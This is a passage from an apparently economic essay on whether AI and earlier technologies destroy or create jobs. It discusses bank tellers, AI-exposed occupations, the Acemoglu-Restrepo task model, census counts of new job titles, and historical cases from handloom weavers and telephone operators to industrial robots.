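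ATMs reduced the number of tellers in each branch from 21 to about 13. But smaller staffs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. David Autor found that tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. Those changes nearly cancel out, since two thirds as many tellers per branch in 1.4 times as many branches comes to 93 percent of the original number. Tellers also spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards, which gave banks a reason to keep them.

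The number of bank branches also grew because many states loosened their limits on branching in the 1980s and 1990s, as Taylor points out. Banks would therefore have opened some of the new branches without ATMs, so we can't infer the elasticity of demand for branches from this history. At most, it suggests that ATMs and looser rules together made up for the labor that the machines saved.

Many people who tell this story end it around 2010, but teller employment has fallen sharply since then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 608,000 tellers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*. In 2012 it expected employment to edge up from 560,000 in 2010 to 567,000 in 2020, but its estimate for May 2020 was about 424,000, a quarter below that forecast. By 2025 there were 339,200 tellers, more than 40 percent fewer than in 2007, and in *Tellers* the bureau projects another 13 percent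 decline by 2035.

Oks attributes the nearly 30 percent fall in bank branches per person since 2009 to the iPhone, because customers who could pay bills and deposit checks on a phone had little reason to visit a branch. *The Decline of Bank Branching* gives a more complicated explanation, linking branch closures from 2001 to 2023 to depositors who move their money in search of better interest rates. These customers are also more likely to bank online, and they make a local branch less profitable. The pandemic sped up the closures.

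Tellers and cotton workers lost their jobs for different reasons. People still wore cloth, but cutting its price no longer sold much more of it. Phones let bank customers do without the branch, so making tellers more efficient could no longer save many of their jobs. What happened to tellers could also happen to an occupation that AI now helps. Paralegals may gain work for years because AI makes lawsuits cheaper, then lose it if clients start to settle disputes through software without hiring a law office.

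### Occupations that AI could change now

Changes in the number of workers are hard to interpret because employment equals sales divided by productivity. If an occupation stays the same size, AI may have barely changed its workers' productivity, or it may have raised it a lot while customers bought proportionally more. An occupation may also grow for reasons unrelated to AI.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later the profession still exists, even though US regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, counts Hinton's prediction among the failed forecasts of AI replacing people.

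Regulation and the variety of the work probably explain radiologists' employment better than elastic demand does. A licensed doctor still has to take responsibility for the diagnosis, and radiologists also handle difficult cases and advise other doctors. Faster reading can lower the price of a scan only a little, because the price also covers the machine and the staff who run it, and patients rarely choose a scan by its price.

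**Translators.** Smith reports that the United States has about as many working translators as it did in 2022. Slow adoption of AI can't fully explain this, because free translation software was popular long before ChatGPT. Some clients, such as courts and hospitals, need a person who is accountable for mistakes. Cheap translation may also have led companies to translate documents they wouldn't have translated before, some of which need a person to check them. The number of translators doesn't show which of these matters more. Translators' income could also have fallen while their number held steady, since an agency may pay less for correcting a machine's draft than for a new translation.

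Software developers use AI as heavily as anyone, yet they make up a growing share of US employment. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research finds that employment in coding-heavy occupations has grown more slowly than before, but over the past year job postings for developers have grown faster than postings for other occupations.

Elastic demand is a plausible cause, because many companies have wanted software that they couldn't afford. Demand also has to grow less than it might seem for employment to hold steady. In the GitHub study by Demirer et al., developers with AI released about 30 percent more software, so at that rate customers would have to want only 30 percent more. But some of the new demand comes from companies building AI, and those jobs depend on investors as well as on cheaper software.

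In an essay excerpted in *AI and the future of labor demand* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht cites a government projection that employment of software developers will grow 17.9 percent between 2024 and 2034. He takes it as a sign that extra demand is outweighing the labor that AI saves, but acknowledges that the projection could be badly wrong. The 2012 forecast for tellers supports his caution.

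Employment among paralegals rose by about 11 percent between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 2.5 percent for all US workers, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*. The magazine suggests that AI has increased demand for legal work by lowering its cost, but it doesn't test this. If AI had made paralegals 10 percent more productive, their total output would have grown by about 22 percent in two years (1.11 × 1.10 = 1.22), which would be a remarkable increase. It seems more likely that AI had not yet made most paralegals much more productive and that law firms were busy for other reasons.

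Bessen notes that paralegal employment grew while law firms adopted software that searches documents for evidence. AI may also let paralegals do work that used to go to junior lawyers, which could add paralegal jobs even if clients ordered no more legal work. But a writer in Fortune (2026) doubts that cheaper legal memos will find many new buyers, and points out that accounting software cut bookkeeping jobs even as the wider accounting industry grew.

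Employment of market-research analysts rose by about 6 percent over the same two years. A small company that could never pay for a customer survey may order one when AI does much of the analysis, so elastic demand is plausible here too. But 6 percent is only 3.5 percentage points above the national figure, and an occupation can easily grow that much faster than average without AI.

The number of customer-service workers has fallen by about 10 percent since January 2023, the clearest decline that fits the theory. Making a helpline cheaper to run doesn't lead people to call it more often, so demand is inelastic. The AI assistant in Brynjolfsson's early study raised agents' productivity by about 15 percent. If every employer had seen that gain and the number of questions hadn't changed, employers would have needed 13 percent fewer agents, which is close to the actual decline.

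The match may be a coincidence, because many employers had not adopted such tools, while others moved the work abroad or to self-service websites. Employers also have fewer reasons to keep a person in customer service than in many other jobs. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) compares customer service with interior design, which AI can also help with. Designers visit sites and deal with unpredictable requests, so software can't take over the whole job.

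Employment of secretaries and administrative assistants has fallen by about 15 percent since January 2023, more than that of customer-service workers, but AI may explain less of the decline. The occupation was shrinking long before ChatGPT, as some of the work, such as typing letters and keeping calendars, moved to managers. AI now makes it easier for a manager to do without an assistant. Lower costs create little new demand for this work, since an office doesn't schedule many more meetings just because scheduling costs less.

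### Can anyone measure the elasticity in advance?

Economists could predict which occupations AI would expand if they knew the elasticity of demand for each occupation's output, but they have good estimates for only a few. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report published by OpenAI, Richmond (2026) uses the AI model GPT-5.4 to estimate how much more of each occupation's output customers would buy over two to three years if its price fell by 10 percent. In these estimates, demand is among the most elastic for the work of graphic designers and software developers, and among the least elastic for that of firefighters.

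Richmond combines these estimates with judgments about how much of each job AI can do and whether the law, personal relationships or physical work require a human. On that basis, 12 percent of US jobs are in occupations that could grow with AI, and 24 percent are in occupations that will still need people, but perhaps fewer of them. Another 18 percent face a high risk of automation in the short term, and the remaining 46 percent are likely to change less.

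The estimates are a model's guesses about how customers would behave, and some look odd. Home health aides are listed among the least elastic occupations at 0.8, even though teachers are at 0.3 to 0.45. Forecasting employment from these estimates also requires knowing each occupation's share of the price, because an elasticity above 1 isn't enough to raise employment when other costs are large. Graphic designers could have an elasticity of 1.5 and still lose jobs if their pay is only half of what a client spends on an advertisement.

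## Where do new tasks and occupations come from?

Elastic demand adds work of kinds that people already do. Cheaper wills, for example, may create more work for paralegals. But elastic demand can't explain new occupations such as web administrator and wind-turbine technician. Explaining those requires a theory in which the list of tasks can change. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out such a theory and uses it to estimate how fast American workers lost tasks to machines and gained new ones after World War II.

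### The task model

A model can place all the tasks in an economy on a line, ordered by how well people do them compared with machines. Copying files is near the left end, and persuading a jury is near the right end. The line runs from N − 1 to N, so its length is always 1. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the tasks between I and N.

Automation moves I to the right, so machines take over tasks that people used to do. New tasks move N to the right, which adds work at the end of the line where people are strongest. Because the line has a fixed length, the oldest tasks drop off the left end, as making carbon copies dropped out of office work. Acemoglu and Restrepo fix the length to simplify the algebra, and the results change little if new tasks add to the old ones instead of replacing them. They also assume that firms use machines for every task machines can do, because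 that is cheaper, and that firms take up new tasks immediately.

In the simplest case, every task accounts for the same fixed share of total spending. Labor's share of income then equals the fraction of tasks that people do:

labor share = N − I

Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.40, so the labor share is 0.60 and workers receive 60 of a value added of 100. Automation then raises I to 0.45, and the labor share falls to 0.55. If value added stays at 100, workers receive 55. For workers to still receive 60, value added must rise to 60 / 0.55 = 109.1, so automation lowers the wage bill if it raises value added by less than about 9.1 percent.

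If new tasks then move N to 1.05, people do the tasks from 0.45 to 1.05, and their share returns to 0.60. New tasks always raise labor demand in this model, because they raise both output and labor's share of it. If N never moved, each round of automation would leave people with a smaller range of tasks, and the labor share would fall toward zero. The share has both risen and fallen over the decades, which is one reason economists think new tasks matter.

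In the general case, labor's share also depends on what people and machines cost:

labor share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × (r / w)^(1 − σ))

Γ (gamma) is the fraction of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at their tasks. The letter w stands for the wage divided by workers' productivity, and r for the cost of renting a machine divided by the machine's productivity. The exponent contains σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 1, w and r drop out and the share equals Γ. Acemoglu and Restrepo set σ to 0.8, a value from a study of US manufacturing.

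With σ at 0.8, costs have little effect on the labor share. Suppose Γ = 0.60 and w and r start out equal, so the labor share is 60 percent. A tool that doubles workers' productivity at every task they do, at unchanged wages, halves w but lowers the labor share only to about 57 percent. Output would rise by a much larger percentage than the share falls, so total demand for labor would grow. A tool that makes people faster at all their tasks therefore raises labor demand in the economy as a whole, even though it can cut jobs in an occupation whose customers don't want much more of what it produces.

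### "So-so" automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo think workers have more to fear from "so-so technologies" than from the brilliant machines people worry about. So-so technologies are just good enough to replace a worker but save the firm very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of automated customer service, which replaced human agents although most people consider it poor. Brilliant machines also displace workers, but they make production much cheaper, and the savings raise demand for the tasks that people still do.

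In the simple case, if the same shift from 0.60 to 0.55 happens while the number of workers and machines stays fixed, output grows by a factor of (worker's cost / machine's cost)^0.05. The exponent is the length of the range of tasks that moves between workers and machines. For simplicity, the table treats the cost gap as constant during the change.

| Machine's cost, as a share of the worker's | Rise in output | Change in wage bill |
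|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | −7.8% |
| 50% | 3.5% | −5.1% |
| 20% | 8.4% | −0.7% |
| 10% | 12.2% | +2.9% |

The wage bill rises only if the machine does the work for less than about 18 percent of the worker's cost. A chatbot that costs 90 percent as much as a human agent is far above that threshold.

But the calculation allows no time for investment. Cheaper production makes machines more profitable, so firms buy more of them, and the extra machines raise demand for the people who work alongside them. Competition keeps the price of output equal to its cost, so if some tasks become cheaper and investors keep supplying machines at the old price, wages must rise. In the first row of the table, the wage bill would then end up about 1 percent higher instead of 7.8 percent lower. So-so automation therefore does harm mainly while investment catches up, and mainly to the people it replaces. The model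 has only one kind of worker, so the average gain of 1 percent may not reach a call-center agent who lost their job.

The effect of a machine also depends on local wages. When workers are scarce and expensive, replacing them saves a lot of money. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation appears to have done workers less harm in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is aging quickly, than in the United States.

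### Seventy years of lost and new tasks

Nobody keeps a list of all the tasks in an economy, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the changes from industry accounts. They used 43 industries for 1947–1987 and 61 for 1987–2017, and split the growth of total pay per head of population into four parts:

growth of wage bill = productivity effect + composition effect + substitution effect + change in task content

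They measure the productivity effect by the growth of GDP per person. The composition effect is positive when spending moves to industries that pay workers a larger share of their income. The substitution effect is the change in each industry's labor share due to wages and machine costs, calculated with the formula above. The change in task content is the rest of the change in labor share. If an industry's labor share falls by 3 percent and wages and machine costs explain 1 percent, they attribute the other 2 percent to a loss of tasks.

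They then add up the changes in industries that lost tasks to get the displacement effect, and the changes in industries that gained tasks to get the reinstatement effect. They average the changes over five years to smooth out errors in the data.

| Percent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
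| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the four decades before 1987, new tasks made up for the tasks that machines took over, and pay grew about as fast as output. Over the next thirty years, machines took over tasks faster than new ones were created, and the net loss lowered labor demand by about 10 percent. In manufacturing, the loss of tasks to machines lowered labor demand by about 30 percent, before counting any gains from new tasks.

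Slower productivity growth held back the wage bill more than the loss of tasks did. Growth in the wage bill per person fell by 1.17 percentage points between the two periods, of which the productivity effect accounts for 0.86 points and the change in task content for 0.34. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the two are connected, because new tasks also raise productivity and because lower wages reduce what firms save by automating. The table doesn't support the idea that machines were making the economy so productive that it ran out of work for people.

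The method can't separate automation from task creation when both happen in the same industry at the same time. If banks automate 1 percent of their work and new tasks add 0.8 percent, the method records displacement of 0.2 percent and no reinstatement. Both effects are therefore probably larger than the table shows. This matters for AI, which may well automate and create tasks within a single industry.

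The remainder also includes anything else that changes the labor share. If a few firms gain the power to charge higher prices, profits rise and the labor share falls, and the method counts that as displacement even though machines haven't taken over any tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this problem and leave it to later work. Moving tasks to other countries has the same effect on the figures.

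As a check, they compared their estimates with direct signs of technological change in each industry after 1987. Industries with more robots or more routine jobs lost more tasks, and industries with more new job titles gained more. These links held after they accounted for Chinese imports and offshoring. But each sign alone explains only 8 to 18 percent of the differences among industries, so much of what they call displacement and reinstatement remains unexplained.

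### How to count new occupations

A more direct approach is to look for new work in the names that people give their jobs. The US census asks people to describe their work in their own words. Clerks match each answer to an index of about 30,000 job titles, which the Census Bureau groups into a few hundred broader occupations. If clerks keep finding an answer that fits no title, they tell their managers, who decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add to the index.

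New titles added to lists of occupations show how work changes. *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (Lin, 2011) compared successive lists and found that new work appears most often in cities with many college graduates and a wide variety of industries. Of the 30,900 titles in the 2000 index, 840 were new. For earlier decades, Lin used a Labor Department catalog, and much of the effort went into removing titles that only looked new, such as 310 in the 1991 edition that were old titles under a new name or code.

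The index doesn't show how many people hold each title, so Lin assumed that an occupation's workers are spread evenly across its titles. In 2000, for example, 29 of the 30 titles for network and data communications analysts were new, so he counted 97 percent of workers in that occupation, which included chat-room hosts, as doing new work. He tested the assumption on a 1971 survey that had recorded people's detailed titles. The test was rough, since only 3,885 of the catalog's 12,695 titles appeared in the survey.

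### Are six in ten jobs new?

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) extended Lin's method back to 1940. They estimate that roughly 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles added to the index since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

A new title in the Census Bureau's index of occupations doesn't always mean a new job. Sommeliers entered the index in 2010, although people had long served wine in restaurants. The Bureau adds a title when enough people report it, so a niche job that grows can look new. New jobs can also enter the index late. Orville and Wilbur Wright told the 1910 census that they were inventors of aeroplanes, but "Airplane designer" didn't enter the index until 1950.

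The count of workers is also an estimate, because it relies on Lin's assumption that old and new titles employ equally many people on average, but new titles usually start small. A 2026 follow-up by Autor and colleagues, which used people's actual answers, put 18.3 percent of workers in titles new since 1970, while the older method gives about a third. If the older method overstated the 1940 comparison by as much, the true figure would be about 33 percent instead of 60. The error is probably smaller over eight decades, because new titles have had more time to gain workers, so the true figure may be between the two.

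Some errors instead make the share of new titles look smaller. The Bureau rarely deletes titles that are no longer used, which inflates the number of old titles. The list was also last updated in 2018, so it contains none of the occupations that may have appeared since ChatGPT's release.

Even a perfect count would measure gross rather than net job creation. The evidence does support a weaker claim, still relevant to AI, that perhaps a third to three fifths of today's work is in specialties that were too rare in 1940 to be named in the census. Some of these specialties had not been thought of at the time.

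### Which inventions create work?

To find out where the new job titles came from, Autor and his co-authors compared the text of every US utility patent from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. Their program represents words as points in space, with related words close together, so it can match a patent to an occupation even if they share no words.

The researchers compared patents with occupations in two ways. They call a patent an automation innovation if it resembles the *tasks* in an occupation, as the Labor Department's catalog describes them. For example, their program matched a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine to mail handlers. They call a patent an augmentation innovation if it resembles an occupation's *output*, as its job titles describe it. A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails matched the occupation that includes nail technicians.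 This definition of augmentation includes products and services that need new tasks, so it is broader than making people faster at tasks they already do. For each decade, the researchers kept the closest 15 percent of matches and gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

Many patents count as both augmentation and automation. A system for securing data, for example, counted as augmentation for computer scientists and as automation for office-machine operators. Occupations with many augmenting patents also tend to have many automating ones, with a correlation of 0.74 since 1980. But new job titles appeared about 2 percent faster over a decade in occupations with 10 percent more augmenting patents, while automating patents made no clear difference.

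A growing occupation might attract both inventors and new job titles, so this pattern alone doesn't show that patents create work. Autor and his co-authors therefore looked at breakthroughs from twenty years earlier, which they identified as patents that resembled later patents much more than previous ones. Inventors follow up on breakthroughs for decades, and nobody could have timed a breakthrough to suit the job market of twenty years later. Using only the patents that breakthroughs predict, they estimated these effects on an occupation's employment over ten years:

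| 10 percent more patents of this kind | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmenting | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automating | −0.28% | −0.51% |

The harm from automation seems to have grown since about 1980, while the benefit of augmentation has not. This agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's result, which comes from entirely different data. But the margins of error are so wide that we can't rule out that automation had no effect on employment before 1980, or that both differences between the periods are due to chance. Simpler estimates that don't use breakthroughs show the same shift more clearly, but other causes can distort them more easily. Autor and colleagues consider their measures too new to settle whether automation has sped up.

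The estimates also compare occupations with one another. They show that employers came to want more industrial engineers relative to machinists, but not whether the economy as a whole had more jobs, because the engineers' gain may have come partly from work that shifted away from machinists.

### Demand creates new work too

New occupations come from rising demand as well as from inventions. As the US population aged, it spent more on care and personal services, and new titles appeared faster in occupations that provide them, such as practical nursing and housekeeping. Augmenting patents did little to help these jobs. Occupations that faced Chinese competition after 1990 lost jobs and gained fewer new titles than similar occupations that didn't face it. They had not lagged in new titles in the two decades before 1990.

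Governments can create this demand. During World War II, the US government paid for large factories in some counties and not in others. In the 2026 study, Autor and his co-authors found that by 1950 the share of workers in new job titles was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties that received a plant than in comparable counties. The national average was about 7 percent. The two groups of counties had not differed in 1940. Nearly all the extra new work was related to technology, and much of it seems to have gone to people who already lived there.

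The wartime plants are relevant to the dispute over whether officials can promote "pro-worker" technology. The government bought airplanes and other weapons on a huge scale, and new specialties grew up around making them, without officials having to predict which inventions would help workers. But the government's aim was to win the war, and 0.35 points is a small gain from factories that each cost at least $10 million in 1940s money.

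### What the model implies for AI

AI can move both points on the line. It moves I when software reads e-mails that paralegals used to read, and N when somebody has to do a new task, such as testing how that software fails. Autor and his co-authors leave open which effect will be larger. Their patent data suggest that both will be common and will often affect different people. Between 2010 and 2018, patents that augmented the work of computer scientists most often automated the work of technicians and clerks.

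The US decomposition gives a rough idea of how much reinstatement AI would have to bring. Suppose AI doubled the displacement effect of 1987–2017, from 0.70 to 1.40 percent a year, while reinstatement stayed at 0.35 percent. The net effect would be to reduce labor demand by 1.05 percent a year. If output per person kept growing by 1.54 percent a year, pay per person would still grow, but only by about half a percent. For pay to keep pace with output, as it did in the postwar decades, new tasks would have to raise labor demand four times as fast as they did in 1987–2017, and about three times as fast as in the postwar decades.

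This is probably too gloomy about output, because automation on that scale should speed up productivity growth. How much depends on whether AI is so-so. In 2019 Acemoglu and Restrepo thought that several uses of AI might be, because they involved tasks that machines still did badly. AI has since become good at many of those tasks, so the worry applies less widely, though a firm can still replace its helpline with a cheap chatbot that annoys customers. The effect on labor demand depends on the full cost of doing the task, including checking the output and correcting mistakes. A model that costs pennies per answer can still be so-so if a lawyer has to spend an hour checking each one.

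In the model, automation also partly limits itself. If it pushes wages down, firms save less by replacing the next worker and have more reason to look for new uses for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo don't count on this to restore the balance, since the labor share has been falling for decades. New tasks may have become harder to invent, but they find it more plausible that firms and researchers have lost interest in inventing them, because of the tax advantages of machines, large technology companies whose business depends on automation, and shrinking government support for long-term research. If they are right, better incentives could bring new tasks back. But this explanation is their judgment, and their data can't distinguish it from the first.

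Higher incomes from AI could also create new specialties in occupations that AI hardly affects, much as an aging population did in care work. This would take time because new tasks have to spread and workers have to learn them, whereas a firm can install an automating tool in months. Acemoglu and Restrepo think a shortage of suitable skills can slow the spread of new tasks and reduce the gains from them.

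All of this depends on the model's assumption that people are better than machines at the newest tasks on the line, so that every rise in N creates work for people. This was reasonable for earlier machines, because somebody had to design a new machine for each new task. Amodei rejects the assumption for AI, which he expects to be good at the new jobs too.

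## Did earlier technologies create more jobs than they destroyed?

Far more people have jobs today than when the first cotton mills opened in Britain in the 1770s, so new jobs have outnumbered the ones that machines eliminated. But that comparison doesn't show how long the new jobs took to appear, what they paid, or whether the people who lost their work ever got one of them.

### Spinners and handloom weavers

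Machines took over spinning cotton into yarn before they took over weaving yarn into cloth. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Women had done this work in cottages all over England. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) describes the loss of their jobs as the first large-scale technological unemployment. Farm laborers' families could no longer count on the wife's earnings, and they ate potatoes and porridge instead of bread and beef.

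Cheap yarn then created a boom in weaving, which people still did by hand at home. In the best years a weaver earned two or three times as much as a laborer. Allen argues that this prosperity also ended the boom, because high pay made even a crude power loom worth developing. He estimates how the trade rose and fell:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
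| 1780 | 37,000 | none | none |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Handloom weavers' pay fell from 20 shillings a week in 1806 to about 8 in 1820, long before their jobs disappeared. Workers in cotton factories earned about 10 shillings throughout. Power looms can't fully explain the fall, since they wove only a tenth of the cloth in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so newcomers kept arriving, and the competition probably lowered pay too. Few weavers had better jobs to move to, because power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820.

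Job counts alone give too favorable a picture of how cotton workers fared in these years. Acemoglu and Johnson's figures imply that the industry employed about 274,000 people in 1806 and 366,000 in 1820, a third more. But average pay fell from almost 17 shillings a week to 9, so the industry's total wage bill shrank by more than a quarter.

Workers elsewhere gained little at first. Acemoglu and Johnson find that average real wages in Britain were largely flat from the end of the 1700s to 1820 and probably didn't start to rise clearly until the 1830s. Estimates of the total increase between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 percent, or at most about half a percent a year. New kinds of work became common with the railways, and widespread only after about 1850. Workers also had little power to claim a share of the gains, because they had no legal right to bargain collectively and fewer than one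 man in ten could vote before 1832.

In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, but two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying that it could. By the middle of the century, wages were rising and Britain had many new occupations, but the remaining hand weavers earned only a quarter to a third as much as a building laborer.

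### Farm machines

American farmers adopted horse-drawn reapers and harvesters in the second half of the nineteenth century, when farming made up about a third of the US economy. Labor's share of farm income fell from 33 percent to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870, which Acemoglu and Restrepo take as a sign that the machines displaced workers. Total demand for labor still rose. Production and jobs moved from farming to industry, which paid workers a larger share of its income. Labor's share within industry also rose, from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890, as factories created new jobs in farm equipment and cotton milling and, later, in offices.

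We can separate these changes with a rough calculation if we treat everything outside farming as industry and assume, for illustration, that farming shrank from a third of the economy to a fifth.

| | Labor share in farming | Labor share in industry | Farming's share of economy | Labor share overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 33% | 47% | one third | 42.3% |
| Machines displace farm labor | 17% | 47% | one third | 37.0% |
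| Production moves to industry | 17% | 47% | one fifth | 41.0% |
| Industry creates new tasks | 17% | 55% | one fifth | 47.4% |

On these assumptions, the move to industry made up for most of the loss, and new tasks in industry made up for the rest. The whole change took about forty years. The figures measure income, so they don't show how many displaced farmhands got the factory jobs or how long they searched.

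The US economy has not repeated this since 1987. Production has moved from manufacturing to services, but labor receives about the same share of income in both, so the shift has done little to raise labor demand.

### Telephone operators

The best evidence on what happened to individual workers comes from telephone exchanges. In 1920 about 2 percent of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected local calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all the operators were young, white and born in America. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then replaced most local operators with dial telephones and mechanical switches, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that had switched with similar ones that hadn't. Of the 2,846 smaller cities in the study, 261 had switched by 1940.

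After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of young women working there as operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 percent. To find out what became of the existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 of them from one census to the next. They matched the records using family trees compiled by genealogists, because most women changed their names when they married.

Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those from other cities. Women over 25 suffered most and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that 51 were working again after a year, but many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

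The next generation of young women fared better. They were as likely to have jobs in cities with dial telephones as in cities without them. Operators' share of young women's jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurants rose by 0.8 points and the share of typists and secretaries by 0.5 points. Other occupations had to gain something because shares add up to 100 percent, but restaurants would have gained less than 0.1 points if the lost jobs had spread across other occupations in proportion to their size. Women in their early twenties more often became secretaries, at similar pay, and teenagers more often went to lower-paid restaurant work.

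The finding that overall employment held up is uncertain. The switch eliminated operator jobs for about 0.7 percent of all young women. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that young women's employment rate didn't change, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way. So by the usual statistical standard, they can't quite rule out that employment fell by the full number of lost jobs. They also can't rule out that wages rose or fell by up to 10 percent.

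Greater productivity doesn't seem to have created the replacement jobs. Dial switching saved too little money to raise demand across a city. Most of the extra secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret these jobs as new work that employers created because so many young women were available. But lost jobs seem to have outweighed new ones in cities that depended on manufacturing, and where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

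The country as a whole also had a long time to adjust. Inventors had a working automatic switch in the early 1890s, but AT&T didn't start installing automatic switches until the late 1910s and didn't finish until 1978. In a separate study, Feigenbaum and Gross say this took so long because the operators' work was tied to nearly every other part of AT&T's business, which the company had to reorganize before it could automate that work.

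### Office computers

Computers took over some office tasks, such as routine bookkeeping, and created others in programming, database design and computer security. They also changed existing jobs, including those of administrative assistants and analysts who assess loan applications. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. Computers caused only some of those changes.

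How soon the new work appeared is unclear. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that technologies destroy jobs before they create them. They cite job-title data from Autor and his co-authors, in which titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of work in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s for 11.4 percent in 2000. On those figures, the surge in new work shows up in 2000, more than twenty years after the first mass-market personal computers went on sale in 1977. But in Lin's earlier count, the share of workers in new titles fell from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000. The two counts use different lists of titles, so neither settles the question.

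Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, also find that new firms supplied all net job growth between 1982 and 1998, while established firms shrank overall. Workers whose employers shrank therefore often had to find jobs at new companies. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us About Technology and Work*, automation since 1980 has also lowered the real wages of workers whose tasks it took over.

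### Industrial robots

Robots that weld, paint and assemble do little except replace human labor, so they are a purer case of automation than computers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of Americans with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, describe these as the first causal estimates of how robots affect local labor markets in the United States.

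No agency counted robots by town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred each area's exposure from its industries. If carmakers add 10 robots per thousand workers and a tenth of an area's workers make cars, the area's exposure rises by 1 robot per thousand workers. The two economists compared changes in employment and wages from 1990 to 2007 in areas with high and low exposure. An American industry might buy robots because it is already in trouble, which would make robots look more harmful than they are. The economists therefore relied on how fast the same industries adopted robots in Europe, which depends little on conditions in American towns.

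A 0.2-point drop in the share of people with jobs means two fewer people working per thousand. If about 60 percent of people work, one robot per thousand workers is 0.6 robots per thousand people, so each robot eliminated about three jobs. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between the early 1990s and 2007, so the total drop was also about 0.2 points. Most of the losses were among blue-collar workers in routine manual jobs.

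Comparisons between areas miss any gain that spreads across the whole country. If robots make cars cheaper, buyers in areas without car plants benefit too, and they spend the savings on other things. Acemoglu and Restrepo add these gains using a model of trade between areas, which roughly halves the loss they find locally. Their national estimates therefore depend on the model as well as the data.

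Studies of other places have found smaller losses or none. Wolfgang Dauth and his colleagues used a similar design to study Germany, which has many more robots per worker. They found that robots eliminated factory jobs but that service industries added about as many. Factories mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people.

Studies of individual firms often find that robots raise employment. Feigenbaum and Gross cite three in which automation raised demand for labor in the firms or industries that adopted it. One of them, by Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, found that Spanish manufacturers that bought robots added jobs while competitors that didn't buy them lost jobs. Robots can therefore raise employment at the firms that adopt them even if they reduce it overall. Autor and colleagues report similarly mixed findings on the labor share, which has fallen in many industries and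 firms that adopted new technology, with prominent exceptions.

### What 127 studies found

*Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022) reviewed 127 studies, published between 1988 and April 2021, on technology and employment in rich countries since the 1980s. Among the studies that estimated a net effect on employment, 29 percent found a gain and 18 percent a loss. Another 35 percent found that the effect depended on the technology or the group of workers, and the remaining 18 percent found negligible or inconclusive effects.

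In the abstract, Hötte and colleagues conclude more confidently that job creation appears to more than offset displacement. They base this mainly on how many studies found evidence of job creation. Of the 79 studies that looked for reinstatement, 81 percent found some. But they counted a study as supporting reinstatement if demand rose for a single group of workers, even if it fell for others. They also counted each study equally, regardless of the size of its effect. Modestly more of the net estimates are positive than negative, but most point in neither direction.

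Evidence of displacement varies a lot by technology:

| Technology or measure | Studies that looked for displacement | Share that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 15 | 87% |
| Productivity growth | 17 | 76% |
| Computers and communications | 37 | 62% |
| Innovation reported by firms | 12 | 25% |
| Other measures | 30 | 73% |

Innovation looks best for workers because it includes new products, which mostly create jobs. New production methods have mixed effects. Studies that measure technology by productivity growth lean toward net job losses. Computers mostly helped highly skilled people, service workers and people doing non-routine work. Hötte and colleagues conclude that robots generally created enough jobs to offset the losses, and suspect that many of the new jobs were in making and maintaining the robots.

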